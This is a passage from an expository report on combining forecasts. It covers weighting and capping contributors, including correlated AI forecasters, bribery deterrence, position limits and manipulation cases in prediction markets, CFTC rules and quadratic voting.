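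The choice of method for combining forecasts hardly matters when the inputs are already similar. *AIA Forecaster* reports Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs of its system, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. A single run scored 0.1182.

Trimming removes extreme forecasts, but it may miss a compromised expert who exaggerates by 15 points and stays within the range of the other forecasts. A cap on weights limits the damage in both cases. Trimming also discards the forecast of someone who has noticed something the others missed, while a cap keeps it in the average.

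### What unequal weights can gain

Weighting by skill works well under the right conditions. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, scored each person by how much leaving that person out changed the crowd's accuracy. They dropped everyone who made the crowd less accurate and weighted the rest by their contribution. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The score resembles the leave-one-out test described earlier, except that here the organiser knows the right answers and can tell useful from harmful influence.

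The Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, also gave more weight to people with good records. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the project's polls with prediction markets, with more than 2,400 participants forecasting 261 events. Market prices beat the simple mean of the polled forecasts. Polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and corrected the overall level of confidence. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60 percent in its first year and 78 percent in its second. Those margins reflect training, teamwork and the confidence correction as well as weighting.

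A simpler way to use skill is to pick the best few people and weight them equally. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, note that combining about five top performers has worked well across many settings. Recent tournaments for AI forecasters, or "bots", show the same pattern. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ranked 173 bots on one set of questions, then compared teams of the best ones with a team of ten expert humans on 99 other questions. The top bot alone scored 4.5 points per question below the humans. Teams of 2 to 10 bots scored about 2 below, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the top ten bots in the summer tournament were 0.26 points behind the humans, while all 274 together were 12.08 behind.

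If no contributor's weight can exceed 5 percent, an average needs at least 20 contributors. In the spring tournament, performance had begun to dip beyond ten bots, so a ceiling much below 10 percent would have forced weaker bots into the team. Using the median doesn't remove this problem, since Metaculus already used it to combine yes-or-no forecasts.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested learned weights in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker members of a group could match its strongest.

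| Result for 1,121 weaker pairs | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat the strongest model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Came within 5% of its Brier score | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Did at least as well as both members of the pair | 95.7% | 65.7% |

The test favoured learning in two ways. Each pair had roughly 500 or more resolved questions to learn from, drawn at random from the same pool as the test questions. The learned weights also didn't have to add up to one, so they could correct forecasts that were too high overall as well as favour the better model. When Peng and colleagues combined log-odds instead of probabilities, learning raised the success rate only from 4.6 to 7.5 percent. Still, with hundreds of past answers and clear differences between forecasters, strictly equal weights probably lose real accuracy.

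### Pooling people and AI models

AI forecasters now deserve serious weight. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, as de Neufville reports. But standalone accuracy doesn't settle how much weight an AI should get beside people. If y is the outcome, g the human or market forecast and f the AI's, the weight on the AI that minimises average squared error is

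λ = average of (f − g)(y − g) / average of (f − g)².

The top line is positive when the AI tends to disagree in the direction of the truth. A weaker forecaster can easily meet this condition. When *AIA Forecaster* used a harder benchmark of heavily traded markets, the AI scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a mix with about a third of the weight on the AI did better than either, at 0.106. With scores that close, adding the AI helps as long as the correlation between its errors and the market's is below about 0.94.

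Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gain with much weaker models. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four open-weight models had a Brier score 25 percent worse than the existing market, crowd or statistical forecasts. Adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35 percent. The models' corrections were larger where the market was thin or the crowd small. The models made their forecasts without seeing the existing ones. When the researchers showed them the existing forecasts, the gain from combining fell by about half, because the models' forecasts then contained less independent information.

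*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 and found that groups mixing people and AI models beat both all-human and all-AI groups. Their explanation is that the AI models were individually more accurate and the people were more varied.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result from a venture-forecasting tournament. Combining the best human with the best AI gave a correlation of 0.67 between forecasts and results, lower than the AI's alone. Every larger group, including one of all the evaluators, also did worse than the AI alone. Standard combining methods such as Borda counts let weak evaluators dilute a strong one. Equal weights had the same drawback in the first example, and a low cap would have had much the same effect here.

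### Why many copies count as one contributor

An AI model can be run a hundred times at little expense, and each run's forecast can be added to a panel. Averaging can't remove the part of the error that every run repeats, just as it can't remove a bias that a whole panel shares.

Suppose ten people make forecasts with independent errors, each with a variance of 0.04, and one AI model submits 90 runs through separate accounts. Each run has an error variance of 0.03, of which 0.02 is common to every run. Equal weights per account give the model 90 percent of the average and a total variance of 0.0163. If the organiser averages the 90 runs first and counts the result as one of eleven contributors, the variance falls to 0.0035. This simple rule is close to optimal, since the best weights would give the model about 17 percent and a variance of 0.0033. Extra runs are still useful because they make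 the model's forecast steadier, though they do not add new contributors. *AIA Forecaster* found sharp gains from one run to five and a modest further gain up to 15.

Giving one model several personalities doesn't make its forecasts independent either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's work on bots, reports that averaging the forecasts from such personalities brought little or no improvement in small tests. The review recommends combining three to seven runs across different model families.

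Models from different companies can still make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models would never bring the total to 1.3.

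Some of that 0.77 correlation is due to luck. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. Metaculus's human crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the unpredictable part of the outcomes can't be larger than that. Luck could therefore explain a correlation of about 0.5 at most, which leaves a good deal of shared error that luck doesn't explain. The models were also older and worked without web search, so the 0.77 figure may not hold for current systems.

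Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested teams of five forecasts on 113 questions, choosing from five newer models and taking at most three forecasts from any one. The best of the 101 possible teams took two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained specially for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. No model reached the limit of three, so the limit did not lower the best score. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could nearly replace the other. The study used only 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the best team could easily be different on another set of questions.

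*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more than a better one, as Grok 4 did. An organiser can therefore average all runs of each model first, check how strongly different models' past errors correlate, and cap the combined weight of any group whose errors are strongly correlated. A group could also include people who consult the same chatbot before forecasting. Spiro looked for such an effect among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's release and found no clear sign of it, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

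### Making bribery expensive

A ceiling on weights also changes what a bribe can achieve. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) imagine a city that will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers, depending on the average of 20 experts' probabilities of a severe flood. The city has $5 million to pay the experts for accuracy. An expert who says 90 percent gets about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't. A construction company wants the city to spend more and can promise experts a share of every dollar spent.

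Payments for accuracy barely punish a small lie, because the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration while the effect on spending grows in proportion to it. So every bribe buys some exaggeration. Under the payment rule in this example,

extra spending = 3 × total share promised × slope² / (city's budget × number of experts),

where the slope is the change in spending, here 100 million dollars, if every expert moved from 0 to 1. The company must pay its bribes on all the spending, including the 30 million that would have happened anyway. If the extra spending is small enough, bribery loses money.

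The budget needed to deter a briber therefore grows with slope²/number of experts. Each expert's influence is the slope divided by the number of experts, so for a given slope the necessary payments fall in proportion to that influence. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, a budget of this size is necessary and, with their payment rule, sufficient. In the example, 5 million dollars deters a company that gains less than about 10 cents from each dollar of spending. With 200 experts, the same budget deters one that gains up to a dollar.

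The same arithmetic applies to unequal weights if the organiser pays most of the money to the most influential experts, except that the effective number of contributors replaces the head count. In the ten-forecaster example, the best weights have an effective number of 3.6. Capping weights at 0.2 raises it to 9, which cuts the payments needed to deter a briber by 60 percent.

No finite budget guarantees complete honesty if experts have their own stake in the decision, such as a house beside the proposed barrier. Wüthrich and colleagues also show that no budget can rule out manipulation when the decision changes abruptly at a threshold, as with a rule that requires a licence once the average forecast passes 35 percent. Spreading a fixed budget over more experts also gives each less reason to work carefully. With 200 experts, the most any of them could earn falls from $125,000 to $12,500.

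## Position limits in prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market set their own weights by choosing how much to bet. A position limit caps the largest weights and also changes what the price measures. The same five traders can produce a price of 40, 35 or 30 cents, depending on how the exchange defines the limit and how the traders treat risk.

### Three prices from one set of beliefs

Suppose a one-dollar contract on an event trades at price p, and a trader with wealth W believes the event has probability b. If this person buys x contracts, they end up with W + x(1 − p) if the event happens and W − xp if it doesn't. One common assumption is that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means that they care about percentage gains and losses and avoid any bet that could ruin them. The best number of contracts is then

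x = W(b − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A negative x is a bet against the event. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so the x's must add up to zero, which gives

p = (W₁b₁ + … + Wₙbₙ) / (W₁ + … + Wₙ).

The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies how those weights change as questions resolve. If a trader gives an event probability b and the market price is p, the trader's wealth is multiplied by b/p when the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. Wealth moves to traders who gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market did, exactly as Bayes' rule would move belief between rival theories.

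This limits how much worse the market's forecasts can be than any one trader's over a long run of questions. A forecast's logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The market's total loss can exceed a trader's by at most ln(1/s), where s is the share of the money that trader started with. For someone who began with 1 percent, the gap is at most about 4.6, however many questions follow. The guarantee assumes that traders keep their winnings in the market and can bet them.

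Charles Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, made different assumptions. His traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected profit, and each can spend the same number of dollars. Everyone who believes more than p spends the full amount on the event and gets 1/p contracts per dollar. Everyone who believes less spends it all against the event and gets 1/(1 − p) per dollar. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, which happens when

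p = share of traders who believe more than p.

Such a price can be far from the average belief. At a price of 0.30, three tenths of the traders put the probability between 0.30 and 1, and the rest put it between 0 and 0.30, so their average belief could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.51.

An exchange can also limit contracts instead of dollars. Risk-neutral traders then all hold the same number, on one side or the other. The market balances when as many traders have beliefs above the price as below it, so the price is the median belief.

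The table applies the three formulas to the five forecasts from earlier sections: 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 percent.

| Traders | What the price measures | Price in cents | Price if the 90 becomes 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-wealth, equal wealth | Mean belief | 40 | 41.8 |
| Risk-neutral, equal dollar limit | The p that a share p of traders exceed | 35 | 35 |
| Risk-neutral, equal contract limit | Median belief | 30 | 30 |

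In the middle row, the price equals one trader's estimate of 35 percent. That trader is indifferent to trading at that price and takes whatever part of a full stake balances the market.

A tight limit makes the lower two rows more realistic. Someone with $100,000 who may stake only $100 risks very little, so they will bet the full $100 whenever they clearly disagree with the price. The size of the bet then no longer indicates how strongly they disagree.

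### One rich trader and nine others

Suppose nine log-wealth traders have $100 each and believe an event has a probability of 0.50. A tenth has $9,100 and believes 0.80. The tenth holds 91 percent of the money, so the price is

(900 × 0.50 + 9,100 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.773.

If each person can bring at most $100 to the market, the price falls to 0.53 and the effective number of contributors rises from 1.2 to 10. Whether this improves the forecast depends on who was right.

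| Most that each trader may bring | Price | Error if the truth is 0.80 | Error if the truth is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.773 | 0.027 | 0.273 |
| $900 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| $100 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Limiting a trader who is right does about as much damage as failing to limit one who is wrong. By expected squared error, the $100 limit is better than no limit when the rich trader has less than about a 50 percent chance of being right. The $900 limit is better than either when that chance is between about 30 and 70 percent. An exchange that has no idea whether its largest traders are well informed should probably choose a loose limit over a tight one or none.

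Without a position limit, traders who forecast well can gain influence over the price by winning money from those who don't. If the event happens, the rich trader's share of the money rises from 91 to 94 percent. If it doesn't, the share falls to 80 percent. If the true probability were 0.50 on every question and nobody changed their forecast, it would typically take about ten questions for the other nine traders to hold half the money. That is reasonable for a market on monthly inflation figures, where ten questions take ten months, but ten presidential elections take about 40 years. If the exchange limits everyone to $100 on every question, traders don't gain influence by being right.

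These figures treat the limit as if it shrank the rich trader's fortune. Actual position limits restrict only the stake, which gives slightly different results. Without a limit, the rich trader stakes only $1,082 of the $9,100, because betting more would be too risky at 77.3 cents, so any limit above $1,082 has no effect. With a $100 limit, the trader stakes the full $100 and the price settles at 0.55. The price would be the same if the trader believed the probability was 0.60 or 0.99.

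### The French trader of 2024

In the best-known real case, which resembles the example, a French trader bet heavily on Donald Trump in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. He used Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market with no position limit. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) put the bet at $45 million in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and write that it temporarily raised Trump's odds. Polymarket's price for a Trump win rose above 60 cents in October, while the main poll-based models had the race near even. Many commentators suspected an attempt to create an impression of momentum.

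Trump won, and the trader, who had spread his bets over several accounts, made tens of millions of dollars. Calling himself Théo, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had no political aim and thought the polls were missing Trump voters. He had paid for private surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he thought some would hide their own choice.

A tight limit would have kept that research out of the price, and would probably have prevented it altogether. Limited to $3,500, he could have bought 7,000 contracts at 50 cents each. He thought each was worth 80 cents, so his expected profit would have been $2,100, which is not enough to pay for a survey. The nine traders in the example have fixed beliefs, but real traders decide how much to find out, and the limit on their bets affects that decision.

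His success is only limited evidence that he had the odds right, though. If you had thought before the election that the true probability was equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.50, the win should have raised your confidence in 0.80 only from 50 to 62 percent. He also won bets on related contracts, such as the popular vote, but the outcomes were correlated, so those wins add less evidence than independent ones would. The episode is good evidence that a huge bet can come from someone with real information, but not of how often that happens.

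### What profits reveal about large traders

Combined monthly volume on Polymarket and Kalshi, its main US-regulated rival, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). The paper reviews several 2026 studies of individual trades on the two platforms, which found that a small group of sophisticated traders captures most of the gains and that those gains come from retail traders.

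This supports the wealth-weighting argument up to a point. If the same few people keep winning, they will have more to bet, and a low limit would hold them back. But a profitable trader isn't necessarily a large one, and some make their money without forecasting anything, by quoting prices at which others can always buy or sell. Profits are therefore only a rough substitute for a direct test of a limit, which would need something like the leave-one-out test described earlier to estimate how accurate the price would have been without its largest accounts.

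Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that paid out if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. A trader could buy the contract, then place large Bitcoin orders on the Binance exchange in the last ten seconds to push the price above its starting level. When the market price implied at least a 90 percent chance for one side, that side normally lost 1 percent of the time, but it lost 34 percent of the time when a late push went against it. The researchers identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the affected windows and broke even in the rest. They picked the accounts by their profits, so a few may have been lucky, but the general pattern is hard to explain innocently.

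Those 821 accounts won by changing the outcome, and each win gave them more money to do it again. Anyone who judged them by their winnings would think they were brilliant forecasters. A position limit would reduce the profit from pushing the price, but a change to the contract worked without one. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. Accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in a similar period after it.

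Insiders raise a different problem, because their large bets make the price more accurate while taking money from everyone on the other side. A position limit protects the other traders but makes the forecast worse. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) mentions allegations that people traded on advance knowledge of military action, including the removal of foreign leaders. The same problem would arise if an employee at an AI company bet on the date of its next release.

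### Whether manipulation lasts

A large trader may be mistaken, well informed or able to change the outcome. A large trader may also be a manipulator in the narrower sense, someone who wants to move the price itself, perhaps to make a candidate look viable or a regulation look doomed, and is willing to lose money to do it.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. In the ten-trader example, if the true probability is 0.50, the rich trader holds about 1,400 contracts bought at 77.3 cents each but worth 50 cents on average, for an average loss of $382 to the other nine. The chance to win that money attracts people who will study the question and bet against the error, and they may prepare in advance if they expect manipulators. A $100 limit on each trader's stake would cut the average loss to $9. It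 would also limit how much any one trader could earn by correcting the price, so the incentive to correct it would shrink along with the error.

The argument holds only if other traders know that manipulation is possible, can work out the right price and have the money to act. Manipulation has failed in some laboratory experiments and succeeded in others. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some participants to push the price in one direction. According to Dai and colleagues' summary, the other participants anticipated the bias and discounted it, so the market remained accurate. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013), Deck, Lin and Porter gave manipulators ample funds and no incentive except to mislead. These manipulators could destroy the market's ability to combine information, and they fooled people who relied on its prices. Laboratory markets are small and short,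 and the participants are usually students guessing about abstract quantities.

Earlier field tests suggested that prices recover quickly from manipulation. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf made 15 trades in two linked election markets in 2000 and also studied historical attempts at manipulation. They found that prices soon returned to normal. But historians can't observe what the price would have been without the attempt, and 15 trades are too few to detect a small, lasting effect.

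Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a platform with about 10,000 active users at the time. Its users traded mainly for leaderboard rank and for winnings they could give to charity. The researchers randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three treatments: a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

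The effects were still visible after 60 days. Prices moved back fairly fast in the first week and more slowly after that. They recovered better in markets with more traders, more comments, or a matching market on another platform, which gave people an independent estimate. A follow-up with a currency exchangeable for US dollars produced broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the lasting effects to traders who learn from the price, so that a false move changes what they believe. They also suspect that 5 points was small enough to look plausible, and that a much larger jump might have convinced fewer people.

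This is the best evidence that manipulation can last, but it is weaker evidence for position limits. The trades were small, and whether a limit would have stopped them depends on the size of the market. On Manifold an algorithm takes the other side of each trade. It holds reserves of Yes and No shares and sets the price of Yes at

No shares / (Yes shares + No shares).

When a trader spends money on Yes, the algorithm adds that amount to both the Yes and No reserves, then gives the trader enough Yes shares to return the product of the reserves to its previous value. If each reserve starts with 1,000 shares, the price starts at 50 percent. Spending 106 raises it to 55 percent, and spending 2,000 raises it to 90 percent. A limit of 100 would keep a single trader from moving the starting price by more than just under 5 points, while a limit of 3,500 would let them push it to 95 percent.

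A single dollar limit can be far too loose for an obscure question and needlessly tight for a popular one. A thinly traded contract on an AI licensing bill might need a limit of a few hundred dollars, while a presidential contract with hundreds of millions of dollars bet on it could absorb a million-dollar bet. An exchange could instead base each limit on how far the largest allowed bet would move the price, and raise the limit as trading grows.

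### A simulation of biased large traders

Smart and colleagues approached the question with a simulated election market. Each simulated bettor starts with between $100 and $1,000, receives a noisy signal of the true state of the race in every round and updates an estimate:

new estimate = (1 − s) × (signal − bias) + s × old estimate.

Here s is stubbornness, which averages 0.3. At that level, less than 3 percent of an old opinion remains after three rounds, compared with about 73 percent at 0.9. The researchers then added a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a biased view of the race.

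The whale could move the price for a while, in proportion to its share of the money times the size of its error, but the market usually corrected itself. The log-wealth formula gives the same product. In the ten-trader example, the rich trader moves the price by 0.91 × 0.30, or 27 points. The shift was larger and lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or followed the market price instead of their own signals. This fits the Manifold result, where an outside source of estimates helped prices recover.

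From this, Smart and colleagues conclude that regulators of election markets should consider limits on trade sizes or total budgets, where they can enforce them. However, their simulation only covers the case where the whale is wrong and the other traders receive signals that are right on average. If the whale were right, as Théo was, and the crowd shared the pollsters' error, the same limit would keep the price wrong for longer. Smart and colleagues describe their advice as precautionary and stress that the effect of market prices on voting is unresolved.

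### Comparing platforms

The obvious way to settle the matter is to compare platforms with different limits. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the early evidence that prediction markets are accurate came from markets with tight limits. The Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt began as academic projects, and US regulators tolerated them on condition that stakes stayed small. PredictIt's limit was $850 per contract in 2024 and is now $3,500. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million.

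Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that 93 percent of markets on PredictIt, which had the tightest position limit, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, which had no limit.

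That ranking is not good evidence of the limit's effect, because the platforms listed different questions, and this alone could produce gaps of that size. If every platform got 95 percent of easy questions right and 60 percent of hard ones, a platform with 90 percent easy questions would score 91.5 percent, and one with 20 percent easy questions would score 67 percent. The platforms also differed in their fees, in whether traders used dollars or cryptocurrency, and in who could join. PredictIt allowed at most 5,000 traders per contract, and Polymarket was closed to US residents.

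Even for identical contracts, accuracy is hard to compare across exchanges because all the contracts depended on one election. Polymarket gave Trump a higher chance of winning the presidency than PredictIt did, so it came closer to the result, but the same prices would have made PredictIt look better if Harris had won. Clinton and Huang's more informative finding is that prices for the same contract diverged between exchanges. Traders should have closed those gaps by buying on one exchange and selling on another, yet opportunities to do so peaked in the last two weeks before the election. PredictIt's position limit may explain part of that, but the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket needs another explanation.

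A convincing test would vary the limit within one platform. An exchange could list several hundred similar questions, randomly assign each a high or low limit, and compare the accuracy of the prices, much as Rasooly and Rozzi randomised their trades. PredictIt's increase in its limit from $850 to $3,500 is a weaker natural experiment, because it removed its cap on the number of traders at about the same time.

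### Mistakes that a small limit protects

A dollar limit makes one kind of error worse in a predictable way. Suppose 5 percent of traders are devoted to a long-shot candidate and believe the chance of victory is 50 percent, while the other 95 percent correctly believe it is 1 percent. All of them are risk-neutral and face the same dollar limit. By Manski's formula, the price is 5 cents, because 5 percent of traders believe the chance is higher than 5 percent. The price would stay there even if the majority became certain the candidate would lose.

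The cause is that the two sides of the bet cost very different amounts. At a price of 1 cent, a dollar buys 100 contracts on the candidate, and matching them takes $99 on the other side. It therefore takes 99 sceptics at the limit to balance one enthusiast at the limit. Without a limit, a single well-funded sceptic could bet as much as all 99.

Traders also gain little by correcting such a price. If a contract trades at 6 cents and is worth 1, a trader with $3,500 can buy about 3,720 contracts against the event at 94 cents each, for an expected gain of $186. That may not justify an afternoon's research, and if the contract has a year to run, a savings account would pay nearly as much. PredictIt's 2024 fees of 10 percent of winnings and 5 percent of withdrawals would have turned the $186 into a small expected loss. Fees and slow payouts would keep unlikely events overpriced even without position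 limits, so the limits are only part of the cause.

Limiting everyone to the same number of contracts, instead of the same number of dollars, helps because the enthusiasts can't use the low price to buy more contracts than others. The price in the example then falls to the median belief of 1 cent. But a median can fail to reflect a minority's better information. If the 5 percent were insiders who knew that the candidate's rivals were about to withdraw, the price would still be 1 cent.

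Position limits can make the prices of unlikely events hard to interpret. This matters for decisions about AI because many of the questions concern such events, for example a serious accident within a year. A market price of 5 percent could be a real warning, or it could mean that one trader in twenty strongly expects the event and the limit stops everyone else from betting enough to lower the price. An organiser can't tell which from the price alone, but one who can see individual positions could check how many accounts are at the limit, and on which side. If many traders are at the limit and all of them are on the same side, the limit is probably stopping them from moving the price as far as they would like.

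### The rules in the United States

US law lets exchanges set the size of their own position limits. An exchange that offers event contracts to the public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures and swaps, and follow core principles in the Commodity Exchange Act. Core Principle 5 requires it to adopt position limits or "position accountability" for speculators, as necessary and appropriate, to "reduce the potential threat of market manipulation or congestion." Under position accountability, a trader who passes a certain level must explain the position if the exchange asks, and must stop adding to it if the exchange orders it. This is less strict than a fixed limit, and it suits the problem of the informed large trader fairly well because the exchange can ask questions before deciding whether to restrict anyone.

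The principle's stated purpose is to prevent manipulation and congestion, and it doesn't address whether a limit makes the price a better forecast. It applies to speculators, so people who use a contract as insurance can be treated differently. A company that would lose money under a new AI law might buy contracts on its passage to offset the loss, and would do so even at a price it thought too high. A large hedge of that kind moves the price without adding information about whether the law will pass.

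In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how all this should work for event contracts. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice that comes before any proposed rule, gave the scale of the change: exchanges had listed about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and listed about 1,600 in 2025. On Core Principle 5 it asked:

- what an exchange should consider when it sets position limits or accountability levels
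- how to add up one trader's positions across similar contracts, for example those with the same or a similar underlying reference
- whether event contracts should face different limits from other swaps and futures
- whether existing limits are a useful precedent

Separate position limits on similar contracts can let a trader stake far more on one question than any single limit allows. An exchange might list twelve contracts on whether a company will release a certain AI model, one for each monthly deadline. With a $3,500 limit on each, a trader could stake $42,000 on what is nearly a single question. Applying one limit to the combined positions prevents this, but someone has to decide which contracts count as similar. For example, bets on the presidency, the popular vote and the result in Pennsylvania overlap a great deal but are not the same.

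The notice also included questions about margin, which lets traders put up only part of what they could lose. Traders must now put up the full amount, so their own money limits the size of their positions. If they had to put up only a tenth of that amount, $3,500 would support a position ten times as large. A limit on the money posted would then do very little to restrict position size, and exchanges would need to limit the number of contracts or the potential loss instead.

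Since then the CFTC has finished two rules on event contracts, neither mainly about position size. On December 4, 2026, it approved a rule on which contracts are contrary to the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes the rule as a test for contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts, and reports that it takes effect 60 days after publication. The agency's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), listed a contract's value for combining information among the factors to weigh, along with threats to market integrity.

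The other rule, approved in November, matters more for position limits. According to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, it brings event contracts under the reporting system used for futures from January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The proposed version set a default reporting level of 25 contracts, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*. If each contract pays one dollar, 25 contracts are worth at most $25, so that threshold would cover many ordinary traders as well as very large ones.

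Identity data lets an exchange apply a limit to each person, however many accounts they open. Researchers could also use records of who held what to recalculate past prices under different limits and see whether the largest traders had made the forecasts better or worse.

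## Quadratic voting: making extra votes cost more

A position limit restricts how far one person's wealth can move a market price, but it hides how strongly a trader at the limit disagrees with that price. Quadratic voting keeps some of that information by charging more for each additional vote. Unlike a market, it is meant to combine people's preferences, such as how they want a chatbot to handle political questions, and it is less suited to combining their knowledge.

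### How the price works

1. The organiser gives every voter the same budget, say 100 credits, and a list of issues.
2. A voter casts v votes for or against an issue and pays v² credits for them.
3. The organiser adds up the votes on each issue, counting votes against as negative, and the sign of the total decides.

Someone who casts 4 votes for one proposal, 3 against another and 1 for a third pays 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. Each further vote on an issue costs two credits more than the one before it. In the original version, voters pay with money, and the organiser divides each person's payment among the others. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also defines a version for choosing among several options, where the option with the highest total wins.

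### Why the price has to be quadratic

Suppose a voter would pay u to get their way on an issue, and believes that each extra vote raises the chance of that by a fixed amount p. If v votes cost cv², the voter's expected gain is

puv − cv².

The gain is largest when the value of a little more voting equals its cost, pu = 2cv, which gives

v = pu / (2c).

Each person's votes are therefore proportional to u. If everyone has the same estimate of p, the vote total is proportional to the sum of everyone's values, and the side with more at stake wins.

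For example, suppose v votes cost v² cents and each vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome. A vote is worth 20 cents to someone with $200 at stake. The tenth vote costs 19 cents and the eleventh costs 21, so this person buys ten. A vote is worth only 2 cents to someone with $20 at stake, who buys one.

Now suppose every vote costs 5 cents. The first person gains 15 cents on each vote, no matter how many they already have, so they buy as many as they can afford. The second would lose 3 cents on each vote, so they buy none. If voters had a fixed budget of credits instead of money, a constant price would lead each of them to spend it all on a single issue.

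Other rising prices avoid this all-or-nothing behaviour but don't make votes proportional to u. If v votes cost v to the power k, votes are proportional to u to the power 1/(k − 1), which equals u only when k = 2.

| Cost of v votes | Votes bought by someone with ten times as much at stake |
|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 100 times as many |
| v² | 10 times as many |
| v³ | 3.2 times as many |

At the first price, one person with $200 at stake would outvote 50 people with $20 each, even though the 50 together have five times as much at stake. At the third price, four people with $20 each would outvote the person with $200.

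### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The weak point in this argument is that it fixes p, the chance that a vote matters, which depends on how everyone else votes. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, dropped that assumption and asked what self-interested voters would do. Their model has two options and N voters who pay for votes with money. Each voter's value is drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, which everybody knows. Voters know their own value but nobody else's, and they don't coordinate. Near a tie, the result shifts smoothly from one option to the other.

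Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, where the side with more at stake always wins, to 1, where it always loses. They prove that expected inefficiency approaches zero as N grows, in every equilibrium in which voters with the same value vote alike. Nearly all voters face almost the same p, so their votes are almost proportional to their values.

The exception is relevant to influence caps because one voter could overturn the result. When values lean one way on average, someone with an extreme value on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to do so. The chance that such a person exists is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, so this hardly matters in a large electorate. It could matter in a committee of twelve, and when people buy votes with money, the rule doesn't prevent it.

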